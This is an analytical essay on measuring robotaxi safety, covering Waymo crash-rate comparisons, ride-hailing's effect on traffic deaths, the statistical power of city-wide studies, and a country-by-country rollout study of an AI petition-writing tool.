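The published counts show how far the result depends on the authors' judgement. Driverless Waymo cars were in 372 of the 736 incidents, and the authors coded 25 as reportable, 39 as maybe and 308 as not reportable. Counting only the 25 gives a rate ratio of 0.12, while counting all 372 gives 1.8, which would make robotaxis look almost twice as crash-prone as human drivers. The coding matters a great deal, but it would have to be very wrong to reverse the finding. Waymo's rate would match that of human drivers only if a reasonable person would have reported about 139 of the 308 incidents coded as not reportable.

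As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at whether the federal record mentioned police involvement. It did for 16 percent of the incidents they had coded "no", 42 percent of the "maybe" group and 68 percent of the "yes" group, which is the expected order. They also infer that they probably overcounted Waymo's reportable crashes, but this is less convincing. Their percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 they counted as reportable. This doesn't prove an undercount either, because police can attend a crash without filing a report.

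Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to code the same kind of narratives with a written rubric. The model classified 26.8 percent of the IIHS's set of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the IIHS's 21.6 percent. If the count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, it would be about 79 instead of 64, and the rate ratio would be 0.39. Edits that should have made no difference changed the model's answer in about 18 percent of cases.

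Another weakness of both human coders and language models is that they rely on narratives written by the robotaxi companies. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The model, given only the company's text, classified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in seven of them. When Jang used the contact points instead, robotaxis were still far less likely than human drivers to be the striking vehicle in a rear-end crash, so that part of the IIHS finding does not depend on the companies' wording.

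### Two answers for San Francisco

Waymo's own peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's safety page applies the same method to newer data and is the source of the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes given earlier. Over the same 271.3 million miles, to the end of June 2026, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death.

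Waymo employees wrote the company's study. The IIHS's analysis is independent, but its driverless mileage and crash reports also come from Waymo. Two of its three authors had helped write the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff.

The two sources differ most on San Francisco. In the IIHS study, it had the smallest reduction of the three larger cities, at 35 percent. On Waymo's page, it has the largest reduction of any city, with 90 percent fewer injury crashes, compared with 71 percent in Phoenix and 65 percent in Los Angeles.

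Part of the reason is that the headline IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. California police data systematically miss many of these, as Waymo (2025) pointed out when it stopped displaying police-reported crash rates. Arizona also has a lower reporting threshold, $300 of damage against California's $1,000. In the IIHS data, about 53 percent of human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix, as one would expect if many minor crashes were missing from the San Francisco figures. For injury crashes alone, the reductions are similar across cities, at 81 percent in Phoenix, 76 percent in San Francisco and 77 percent in Los Angeles, though they rest on seven, five and two Waymo crashes respectively.

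The human mileage is also uncertain. According to the federal estimates the IIHS used, driving in the San Francisco area rose 29 percent between 2023 and 2024, while police-reported crashes fell 4 percent. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. Most of Waymo's San Francisco miles date from 2024, so comparing each year's driving with that year's human crash rate shrinks Waymo's advantage there from 35 to 27 percent. An advantage of 27 percent could be due to chance. If the jump in mileage is an error, the true human rate is higher and so is Waymo's advantage. Either way, the overall result for the four cities hardly changes.

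The biggest discrepancy is in the human injury rate itself.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |

Waymo multiplies its human crash rates by about 1.47 to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report. This adjustment explains almost the whole gap between Waymo's and the IIHS's human crash rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, a factor of about 3.6 remains, probably because of geography. The IIHS used the entire urbanized area, including Oakland, but Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city proper. Waymo starts from county data, divides the map into small cells and weights each cell's human crash rate by the miles its own cars drove there.

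Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a driver in a dense downtown meets more cross traffic and pedestrians than one in a suburb. But it requires estimating how many miles human drivers cover in each small cell, and errors in those estimates would matter most in San Francisco. The under-reporting correction matters less, since without it Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

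### Roads, hours and empty seats

Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the period studied, so the IIHS study excluded freeway crashes and miles from the human data. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes still happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. Nobody has human mileage by speed limit, so the estimate can't be adjusted for this difference. It probably affects the injury comparison most, since slow crashes hurt fewer people.

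*Do time of day and day of week matter*, another Waymo study, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used traffic data to estimate human crash rates by hour. Between midnight and 4 a.m., they were two to six times the overall average, depending on the day and the type of crash. Robotaxis do more of their driving at these hours and in denser areas than human drivers do. Human drivers with the same mix of places and times would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate. Compared with that adjusted rate, Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles.

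This adjustment creates another problem. Crash rates are high at 2 a.m. partly because more drivers are drunk, and a robotaxi removes that risk only if it replaces a drunk driver rather than a sober taxi driver.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, because they have no occupants to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, and 25 of those crashes damaged only property. Of the 33 occupied cars, 18 had crashes that damaged only property. If the empty cars had injured people as often as the occupied ones, the number of crashes with a known or possible injury would have risen from 21 to about 29, compared with about 85 for human drivers over the same distance. Jang estimates that empty cars explain 42 percent of the difference in the share of crashes that injure someone, but most of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer crashes. Airbag deployments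 provide another check, because Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

### Average drivers or professional ones

The average driver may be the wrong standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. Waymo cites some evidence on the effect of old cars, from a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with the company. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

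In July 2026, a dispute arose in New York over whether robotaxis should be compared with professional drivers. The advocacy group Open Plans and a Hunter College transport research programme run by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner, published a report arguing that they should, because robotaxis would replace taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers. Open Plans' *NEW STUDY* put the city's for-hire vehicles at 14 times safer than its average driver. The report's publishers acknowledged that Waymo had about 67 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than for-hire vehicles, but Waymo's rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was one and a half times theirs.

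That last claim rested on three Waymo crashes nationwide and 16 crashes for New York's for-hire fleet, according to *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). City Journal gave the distances as 220 million miles for Waymo and 1.75 billion for the for-hire fleet. At the for-hire rate, Waymo would have had two such crashes, and chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time. The report's confidence intervals overlapped, and the report acknowledged that the two rates might be the same.

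A worse problem was that the report used inconsistent definitions of serious injury. For all New York drivers, it used a broad category that included fractures and concussions, but its for-hire figures used a city category that covers only life-threatening or permanently disabling injuries. City Journal noticed that this gave 13 serious crashes for every fatal one among all drivers, but only about one for every fatal one among for-hire drivers. Applying the citywide ratio to the for-hire fleet gives about 190 serious crashes instead of 16, and a rate eight times Waymo's. It also removes most of the reason to think that for-hire drivers are 14 times safer than everyone else. In the report's data on all injury crashes, Uber and Lyft drivers had slightly more injury crashes per mile than other New Yorkers, and yellow cab drivers had more still.

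Miller (2026) objected in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that in one of the three Waymo crashes, the robotaxi was empty and waiting at a red light when a Tesla hit the line of cars at 98 miles per hour. But human crash rates also include drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light, so leaving out such crashes only for Waymo would bias the comparison.

The authors retracted the safety analysis within weeks. In the revised version, Waymo has 62 percent fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles and 87 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. These figures still fail the basic requirement of comparing the same area, because they compare Waymo's driving in Phoenix, San Francisco and other cities with driving in New York, where Waymo has never carried passengers.

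Schwartz also argues in Streetsblog NYC (2026) that Waymo has driven too little to judge its safety, since its roughly 200 million miles are a thousandth of a percent of what Americans drove over the same six years. He is right about deaths, which are too rare to compare reliably at Waymo's mileage. But the precision of a rate depends on the number of crashes in the smaller group, not on the share of national driving, and Waymo has had enough injury crashes for a reliable comparison.

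The retraction also leaves the original question open. In *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, Open Plans now calls Waymo's preliminary record "encouraging" and still asks for a comparison with for-hire drivers. The request is reasonable, because a robotaxi trip that replaces an Uber ride should be compared with the Uber driver, and one that replaces a trip in the passenger's own car should be compared with the passenger. Waymo replies that no public source gives crashes and miles for taxi and ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

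Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, made an early comparison of robotaxis with human Uber drivers in San Francisco. Over about one million miles, Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had considerably more, and stopped its driverless service in October 2023. Because the two companies' results differed so much in the same city, one company's good record is little evidence of another's safety.

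### What each new city adds

Each launch tests Waymo's safety in a new city. Austin is the clearest example of a city where more driving settled whether Waymo has fewer crashes than human drivers. The IIHS found no advantage there, but it had only two crashes to go on. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Its Atlanta figures, first published that month, are similar. Over 8.6 million miles, Waymo had roughly seven injury crashes there, where human drivers would have had about 56.

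The company has also drawn more from its Atlanta data than they support. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries there, while Waymo had none. But a driver with the typical crash rate would have none about 30 percent of the time by chance.

The agreement between cities makes it less likely that the result comes from one police force's habits or one faulty mileage estimate. But the cities are not independent trials, because the same company picked all five areas and computes all the figures. Denver will be a more demanding test because of its snow, once Waymo has driven enough miles there in winter.

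New cities can also reveal hazards that crash rates don't include. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars stalled in the streets when a power cut put out traffic lights in December 2025. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) also describes cars that parked in bike lanes or blocked emergency vehicles. Crash statistics would include a collision with a stalled robotaxi, but not the delay to an ambulance stuck behind it.

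Robotaxis and human drivers both pass stopped school buses. Cameras on the buses could record violations by both groups, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus, which federal crash reports don't include. Public driverless service had operated in Phoenix for almost five years before the problem drew attention elsewhere, so either the robotaxis there encountered fewer stopped buses or nobody was checking for violations.

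The power cut is even harder to express as a rate per mile. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals as if crashes were independent events, which is roughly true when a single car misjudges a turn. But a power cut can stop many cars at once because they all run the same software, and a fleet could drive 50 million miles in a city without a power cut happening.

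## City-wide crash totals: ride-hailing's record and robotaxis

Robotaxis with a low crash rate per mile reduce a city's total crashes only if they replace enough human driving. Economists studied a similar question when Uber and Lyft spread across American cities from about 2012. Ride-hailing takes some drunk drivers off the road, but it also draws people away from buses and keeps cars moving between fares. Because the companies entered cities at different times, researchers could compare traffic deaths in cities that got ride-hailing early with those that got it late, but they reached opposite conclusions.

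### Traffic deaths after Uber and Lyft arrived

In *The Cost of Convenience*, Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020) combined ride-hailing companies' launch dates with the federal record of fatal crashes through 2016. They used a two-way fixed effects regression with a separate trend for each city. Deaths rose by about 3 percent after the first service launched, and pedestrian and cyclist deaths rose by a similar proportion.

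Their other results suggest that added traffic was the cause. After ride-hailing arrived, people drove more miles on main roads, wasted more fuel in traffic and registered 3 percent more new cars. Drunk-driving deaths did not fall. The rise in fatal crashes was concentrated in large cities and in cities where many people had used public transport. It appeared only in crashes involving fairly new four-door cars, the kind that Uber and Lyft accept. If the cause had been drivers looking at their phones more, crashes involving two-door cars should have risen too.

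*Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Davis, 2021) uses monthly trip counts from Uber, which earlier researchers lacked. The counts cover July 2012 to the end of 2016 for each census tract, a neighbourhood of about 4,000 people. They are on an arbitrary scale, and Uber left out New York and Seattle because public trip records there would have revealed the true numbers.

Anderson and Davis first repeated the usual analysis, using Uber's entry dates and four samples of cities. For all fatal crashes, two estimates were positive and two were negative. For fatal crashes involving alcohol, all four were negative, but none of the eight estimates was statistically significant. They then replaced the entry date with the amount of Uber use in and around each tract, and the estimates became consistently negative. At 2019 levels of use, these estimates imply 6.1 percent fewer alcohol-related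 traffic deaths (214 lives a year) and 4.0 percent fewer traffic deaths in total (494 lives a year).

Anderson and Davis describe these as reductions in US deaths, which overstates them. The percentages cover only the half of Uber's neighbourhoods with the most rides, where the 214 lives are 6.1 percent of about 3,500 deaths and the 494 are 4.0 percent of about 12,400. The whole country averaged about 34,000 traffic deaths a year in their data, so 494 lives would be less than 1.5 percent of the national total.

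The timing of the deaths supports their explanation. About three quarters of alcohol-related deaths happen between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., so any effect on drunk driving should be small during the day. Between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., the estimated effect was close to zero for both alcohol-related crashes and all fatal crashes. Anderson and Davis also tested whether Uber's later growth predicted alcohol-related deaths in the years before Uber existed, and it did not.

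Cairncross, Hall and Palsson (2024), in *VancUber*, studied Vancouver. In 2012, British Columbia's transport regulator told Uber that it would have to charge at least $75 a ride, like a limousine company, and the city then had no legal ride-hailing until January 2020. The regulator was protecting the taxi trade, in which access to a licence sold for 800,000 Canadian dollars. A decision made for that reason is unlikely to depend on the city's crash trend, so the ban is a better natural experiment than most.

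Since Vancouver was the city without ride-hailing, the three economists reversed the usual synthetic control method. They built a mixture of cities that Uber entered in 2013 to estimate what Vancouver would have looked like with the service. They preferred a mixture because single comparison cities gave conflicting answers. The estimated effect of ride-hailing on public transport use was +4.1 percent with Seattle as the comparison, +1.8 percent with Toronto and −3.8 percent with Portland, and the results for deaths were similarly unstable.

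The estimate for deaths remained unreliable with the synthetic control. The best mixture was 84 percent St. Paul and 16 percent Boston, and it matched Vancouver's earlier deaths rather poorly. The interval for the average effect runs from −30.6 to +198.6 percent. For 2017 alone, the estimate was a statistically significant rise of 92 percent, which Cairncross and his co-authors don't believe. Uber and Lyft did 5.6 percent of the driving in the central counties of six large US cities in 2018. With that share, their cars would need more than fifteen times the normal risk per mile to raise deaths by 92 percent.

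Cairncross and colleagues also reviewed 56 articles on how ride-hailing affects public transport, congestion and deaths, and found average effects near zero. Only 12 of the articles concern deaths. Their estimates range from −25.3 to +3.3 percent, with a median of −0.2 percent and a weighted mean of −5.4 percent. Neither average is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the average effect on deaths is uncertain, not necessarily small. A true fall of 5 percent would be larger than the effect Anderson and Davis found.

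### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is probably noise. Entry dates measure availability, and for the first few years Uber was available in many places where few people used it. In Anderson and Davis's broadest sample, average use between 2012 and 2016 was only about 12 percent of the 2019 benchmark. That average includes months before Uber arrived, so use after entry was higher. If it was twice as high, their trip-based estimate implies that Uber's arrival cut a neighbourhood's monthly chance of a fatal alcohol-related crash by about 0.009 percentage points. The standard error of the matching entry-date estimate is 0.020, more than twice that effect, so a study of entry dates was likely to miss it even if the trip-based result is exactly right.

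Anderson and Davis emphasise that entry dates explain less than 3 percent of the variation in Uber use between neighbourhoods and months. This is weaker evidence against the older studies than it seems, because some of that variation is within cities, where every neighbourhood has the same entry date. Those differences don't matter in a study of whole cities. But Uber use also grew much faster in some cities than in others, so such a study averages places where Uber mattered with places where it hardly did.

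Low use is also a reason to doubt the 3 percent rise in deaths. If ride-hailing cars are as dangerous per mile as other cars and all their miles are additional, they must account for 3 percent of a city's driving to raise deaths by 3 percent. They exceeded that share in the centres of the biggest cities by 2018, but probably did not in the average city in the years up to 2016. Barrios and colleagues could still be right if inexperienced ride-hailing drivers crashed more often, or if stopping at the kerb endangered other people.

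The choice of comparison cities may also explain why the studies' results conflict. Uber or Lyft entered 46 of the 50 largest metropolitan areas in the United States and Canada within 22 months. Cairncross and his co-authors point out that by 2015 a standard study was comparing New York, Los Angeles and Chicago with places like Buffalo and Iowa City. If traffic recovered faster after the recession in big cities than in small ones, the regression would attribute the extra deaths to ride-hailing. Including a separate trend for each city helps only if the recovery followed the shape of those trends. The flaw in two-way fixed effects regressions is a less likely explanation, since it rarely produces a significant result with the wrong sign.

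The effect may also differ from city to city. A new ride-hailing service should save more lives where people would otherwise drive home from bars, and cause more deaths where they would otherwise take the train. One earlier study that Anderson and Davis cite examined four cities where Uber stopped and later returned. Alcohol-related crashes fell when service resumed in Portland, but not in Las Vegas, Reno or San Antonio. Uber also left out New York, the American city where ride-hailing is most likely to replace trains, so the national effect could be less favourable than its trip data indicate.

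The trip data are the best evidence on this question, but Uber use wasn't assigned to neighbourhoods at random, and more detailed data can't fix that. It grew fastest where young people moved in and new bars and restaurants opened, and those changes could alter night-time deaths on their own. If residents who used to drive across town to drink can now walk, drunk driving falls with or without Uber. The daytime test would not distinguish this from an effect of Uber, because neither would change daytime deaths.

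Only 214 of the 494 lives saved come from crashes in which police recorded drinking. Anderson and Davis suggest that many of the other crashes also involved alcohol, which police often fail to record. For alcohol to explain the whole effect, Uber must have prevented more deaths in crashes with unrecorded drinking than in crashes with recorded drinking. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if something else was making the same neighbourhoods safer at night.

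### San Francisco and Phoenix before and after Waymo

There is much less evidence on robotaxis. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published difference-in-differences or synthetic control study of how a commercial robotaxi service affected a city's total crashes.

The closest equivalent for robotaxis is a 2024 study by Wang, Zhang and Zheng of autonomous vehicle testing in California. *Beyond Automation*, by Shen, Liang and colleagues, reports that the study used city-level data and found more accidents among other vehicles where companies tested autonomous cars. Wang and co-authors attribute this to disruption by the test cars and to other drivers taking more risks around them. Test cars do a tiny share of any city's driving, so each would have to cause many crashes to change a city's total noticeably. Companies also test in busy, fast-growing places, where crashes might have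 risen anyway.

In a simpler comparison, Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* argued in April 2026 that cities with Waymo have not become safer. ("Vision Zero" is the goal of eliminating traffic deaths and serious injuries.) In San Francisco, traffic injuries rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. In Phoenix, pedestrian deaths rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023.

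The article reports a 2.6 percent rise in San Francisco, but the counts show a rise of 0.4 percent, or 11 injuries. That change is far too small to interpret. If injuries were independent events, the difference between two such years would have a standard error of about 76. The counts are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of about 5 percent.

Robotaxis were already operating in San Francisco in 2023, although the article dates Waymo's service there to June 2024. California fully approved paid driverless service by Waymo and Cruise in the city in August 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. Waymo drove 2.46 million driverless miles in San Francisco that year, according to the mileage figures that Teoh and colleagues used. Cruise, whose crash record was worse, ran driverless cars there until October. The comparison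 is therefore between a year with two fleets and a year with one much larger fleet.

The rise in pedestrian deaths in Phoenix is probably too large to be chance, but Waymo can have had almost no effect on it. Its cars drove 6.5 million driverless miles there in 2023, less than 0.03 percent of the roughly 24 billion miles humans drove on the same kinds of road. If Waymo had replaced that share of human driving with cars that never hit anyone, the expected number of pedestrian deaths would have fallen by about 0.02.

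Neither city has a comparison city, so the figures don't show what would have happened without Waymo. Streetsblog NYC is still right that Waymo's argument has a gap. A Waymo policy manager told the site that the company contributes to safety by getting people out of their own cars, but offered no evidence that it does so.

### How much human driving a robotaxi replaces

A short formula shows why this matters. Suppose humans drive H miles a year in a city and have r crashes per mile. Robotaxis then arrive and drive s × H miles, at 0.32 times the human crash rate, which is the ratio from the insurance institute's study. They add 0.32 × s × H × r crashes. Let d be the displacement share, the share of robotaxi miles that replace miles a human would have driven. The robotaxis then remove d × s × H × r crashes. Dividing by the original total of H × r gives

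change in the city's crashes = s × (0.32 − d)

Crashes fall only if d, the share of robotaxi miles that replace human miles, is greater than 0.32. If robotaxi miles equal 1 percent of human miles and every one replaces a human mile, crashes fall by 0.68 percent. If none does, crashes rise by 0.32 percent, even though each robotaxi is much safer than a human driver. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population.

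The threshold depends on the kind of crash and on whose driving the robotaxi replaces. For non-fatal injury crashes, the rate ratio is 0.19, so injuries fall if d is greater than 0.19. For all crashes, the threshold falls from 0.32 to about 0.2 if the replaced miles are as risky as Scanlon and colleagues estimated for human driving at Waymo's places and hours. It would be higher than 0.32 if robotaxis mostly replaced unusually careful drivers.

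Empty driving limits d. *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed the monthly totals that Waymo reports to California's utilities regulator. Between August 2023 and December 2025, 46 percent of the miles carried no passenger, according to MIT News. A Waymo therefore drives about 1.85 miles for each mile with a passenger, so d is at most 0.54 if all riders would otherwise have driven themselves.

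A ride that replaces an Uber is different because the Uber also drives empty between fares. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reported that New York's ride-hailing cars drive 1.49 miles for each passenger mile. If Uber drivers in California have a similar ratio, a Waymo ride that replaces an Uber ride has a d of about 0.8. Streetsblog SF (2026) reported that Waymo's share of empty driving is close to that of regular taxis. If the shares were equal, a Waymo ride that replaces a taxi ride would have a d of 1.

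There are no public data on what Waymo's passengers would otherwise have done. The best available substitute is an old survey about Uber and Lyft, which Barrios and colleagues cite. Of more than 4,000 residents of seven large metropolitan areas, 39 percent said they would have driven, shared a car or taken a taxi if ride-hailing had not existed. The rest would have used trains, cycled, walked or stayed at home. The table applies these figures to robotaxis, assuming that s is 1 percent and all trips are the same length.

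| What passengers would otherwise have done | d | All crashes | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All would have taken an Uber | 0.80 | −0.48% | −0.61% |
| All would have driven themselves | 0.54 | −0.22% | −0.35% |
| 39% Uber, the rest no car | 0.31 | +0.01% | −0.12% |
| 39% own car, the rest no car | 0.21 | +0.11% | −0.02% |
| None would have travelled by car | 0 | +0.32% | +0.19% |

The rows with 39 percent are probably too pessimistic. Survey respondents had to imagine a world without ride-hailing, but a robotaxi passenger in San Francisco today can easily take an Uber. If 60 percent of robotaxi passengers would have done so and the others would not have used a car, d is about 0.48 and crashes fall. Going by the table, injuries could fall even in a city where crashes rise, since robotaxis have a larger advantage in injury crashes than in minor ones.

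But robotaxis may also create trips. Shen and colleagues studied an Asian ride-hailing platform that added robotaxis in some areas. If customers were willing to take either a robotaxi or an ordinary car, the platform sent one based on availability, so the assignment was close to random. Customers who got a robotaxi then took 23.2 percent more rides a week than those who did not. The absolute increase was small, at roughly one extra ride every six weeks.

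More surprisingly, these customers also took 10.2 percent more ordinary rides, counting only requests that did not include a robotaxi. Some of the increase came from rides shifted from rival apps. But customers who used only this platform also rode more, which suggests that some of the trips were new. Any new trips in human-driven cars reduce d, and enough of them could make it negative. The data don't show whether the extra rides replaced buses, private cars or nothing, and they follow customers for only four months.

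Parking affects d as well. Waymo's cars in California spend an estimated 58 percent of their waiting time parked. Open Plans calculates that their empty miles would rise by 37 percent if that share fell to 33 percent, as it could in Manhattan because kerb space is scarce. These estimates come from the same report whose authors withdrew its safety analysis, so they deserve some caution. In the other direction, the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* reports that Waymo's empty share has fallen as its service has expanded.

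The formula leaves out crashes that robotaxis cause or prevent among other road users without being involved. If a robotaxi's sudden stops provoked crashes between other cars at a fifth of the human crash rate for each mile it drove, the threshold for d would rise from 0.32 to 0.52. Adding up the measured parts can't rule out such an effect. Only the city's total crash count includes everything, so the next question is how large an effect would have to be to show up in that count.

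### How many crashes a study would need

Take the two-city table again, with n crashes in each of its four cells. If crashes happen independently, the logarithm of each count has a standard error of about 1/√n, and combining the four gives 2/√n. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. This gives

n = 4 × 2.8² ÷ (effect)²

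where the effect is the change in the logarithm, 0.051 for a 5 percent fall. Detecting a 5 percent fall therefore takes about 11,900 crashes in each cell. Detecting a fall of 0.68 percent, the most that robotaxis could achieve at 1 percent of human miles, takes about 670,000.

San Francisco has about 2,900 traffic injuries a year. Even if each injury came from a separate crash, a study would need about four years of data before the launch and four years after to detect a 5 percent fall. To detect a 0.68 percent fall, it would need about 230 years on each side. Using the lower rate ratio for injury crashes reduces this to about 160 years.

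A better comparison group would reduce the number of injuries required, but not by enough. If the researcher knew exactly how many injuries San Francisco would have had without robotaxis, only one of the four cells would contribute chance error. The required number would then fall from 670,000 to about 170,000, which is 58 years of San Francisco injuries after the launch.

Changes in deaths are far harder to detect. With 26 deaths in each cell, a study could reliably detect only a fall of about two thirds or a tripling. Small counts are also why researchers learned so little about deaths from Vancouver, even though it offered one of the best natural experiments in the field.

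Waymo's share of driving is uncertain, but it was well below 1 percent in the years with good data. In 2024, its driverless cars drove 13.5 million miles in San Francisco, about 0.13 percent of the roughly 10.5 billion miles humans drove on surface streets in the urbanized area, according to the appendix of the IIHS study. Its share was higher in the city proper, where it did most of its driving. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority complained in its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* that companies don't publish their total autonomous miles by local jurisdiction.

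The share has grown since. Our World in Data put California's driverless taxis at nearly five million passenger miles a month by September 2025, which implies about nine million miles including the empty ones. If half of these were in the city of San Francisco, and the city has a fifth of the area's surface-street driving, Waymo's share would be about 2.5 percent. If every Waymo mile replaced a human-driven one, crashes of all kinds would fall by 1.7 percent. Detecting that would take about 107,000 crashes per cell, or 37 years at 2,900 a year. The half and the fifth are guesses, but no plausible values would make one city's injury count large enough to detect the effect.

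Researchers could reduce chance error by pooling several cities or by counting every police-reported crash instead of only injuries, but shocks that affect a whole city would soon become the larger problem. If these shocks typically move each city's yearly total by 3 percent, as in the earlier example, a comparison between two cities over two years has a standard error of about 6 percent from the shocks alone. Detecting a fall of 0.68 percent would then take about 600 such pairs of cities, however many crashes each city records.

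Studying only the areas where robotaxis do most of their driving would be more efficient. The number of crashes a study needs falls with the square of robotaxis' share of traffic, so a fivefold higher share cuts it by a factor of 25. Suppose a few central districts at night have a tenth of the city's crashes and five times its average robotaxi share. A study of those districts at night would collect crashes ten times more slowly but need only a twenty-fifth as many, so it would take 40 percent as long as a citywide study. Anderson and Davis gained a similar advantage by using data by neighbourhood and hour. A robotaxi study of this kind would need mileage by neighbourhood and hour, and it would miss crashes avoided elsewhere on a passenger's route.

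Waiting for the fleets to grow may help more. To cut a city's crashes by 5 percent, robotaxi miles must reach about 7 percent of human miles if each one replaces a human-driven mile, or 23 percent if every passenger would otherwise have driven their own car. Streetsblog SF reports that Waymo has grown by an average of 15 percent a month in California since August 2023. At that rate, a share of 1 percent would reach 7 percent in about 14 months, though such fast growth from a small base rarely lasts.

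If robotaxis spread as quickly as Uber did, most large cities could have them before their effect on city-wide crash totals is large enough to measure. There may then be few good comparison cities left.

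## Features launched country by country

A company can switch on a software feature for a whole country in a day, while a robotaxi fleet takes years to reach even a few percent of a city's driving. If many people use the feature at once, a few weeks of data can reveal its effect. The drawbacks are that there are fewer countries than cities to compare, and that people read and write across borders online.

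### An AI writing tool for petitions

In 2023 Change.org, the largest online petition site, added a tool that uses an OpenAI language model to draft a petition from a short description of the cause. The company launched it fully in the United States, Britain and Canada on 2 October, but in Australia only in late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used the eleven weeks in between as a natural experiment, with Australia as the comparison country.

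The researchers downloaded 1.5 million petitions and used about 279,000 English-language ones from the four countries in their main comparison. For each country and week, they calculated the median length and reading level, and the share of petitions that received a comment from a supporter within 30 days. To measure similarity, they used a language model to convert each petition into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared every pair of petitions from the same country and week. Two petitions with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated ones score much lower.

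| | Usual level | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 110 | +54 | +47 to +60 |
| Median reading level in US school grades | 8 | +1.5 | +1.1 to +1.8 |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.24 | +0.056 | +0.049 to +0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | about 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to +1.3 points |

The median petition became 49 percent longer, and petitions became 23 percent more similar to one another. "Stop" and "let" had been among the most common verbs in titles, and after the launch "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent.

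The fall in comments could be due to chance. The upper end of the interval is a rise of 1.3 points, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a considerable fall is possible. The share of petitions that reached ten signatures did not improve either.

These figures estimate the effect of making the tool available, not of using it. Corpus and colleagues estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries that had it, based on a classifier built to recognise its drafts. If the share was exactly half, and the tool made no difference to the other petitions, its effect on the petitions it drafted would be twice as large, a fall of 5 points (interval −12.7 to +2.7). The length figure can't be doubled this way because it is a change in the median, not the average. People in all four countries could also use ChatGPT by then, so the study measures the effect of putting a drafting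 tool on the site, which is narrower than the effect of AI writing in general.

Puzzlingly, independent raters scored petitions from after the launch almost one standard deviation higher for both quality and persuasiveness. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may lack local detail, that readers may suspect AI, or that people who put less work into a petition may share it less. Another possibility is that supporters have limited time. If every petition becomes more persuasive but people still support the same number, the tool could help each writer compete without changing the national average. A comparison between countries can't separate these explanations.

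### One comparison country and a six-month gap

From April to September 2023, Change.org tested the tool on some users in the three early countries and kept changing the instructions it gave the model. Corpus and colleagues don't know who had access during those 26 weeks, so they excluded them from the analysis. The "before" period ends around the start of April and the "after" period begins in October, so the parallel trends assumption has to hold across the gap. If Change.org chose its test users at random, its records would provide better evidence than the rollout does.

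The choice of baseline also affects how bad the comment result looks. In most weeks after the launch, the estimated fall was about 5 points, twice the overall estimate. The weekly estimates use only the last week before the test as a baseline, while the overall estimate uses all 65 weeks. Half of the weekly fall is probably due to the early countries doing unusually well relative to Australia in that baseline week.

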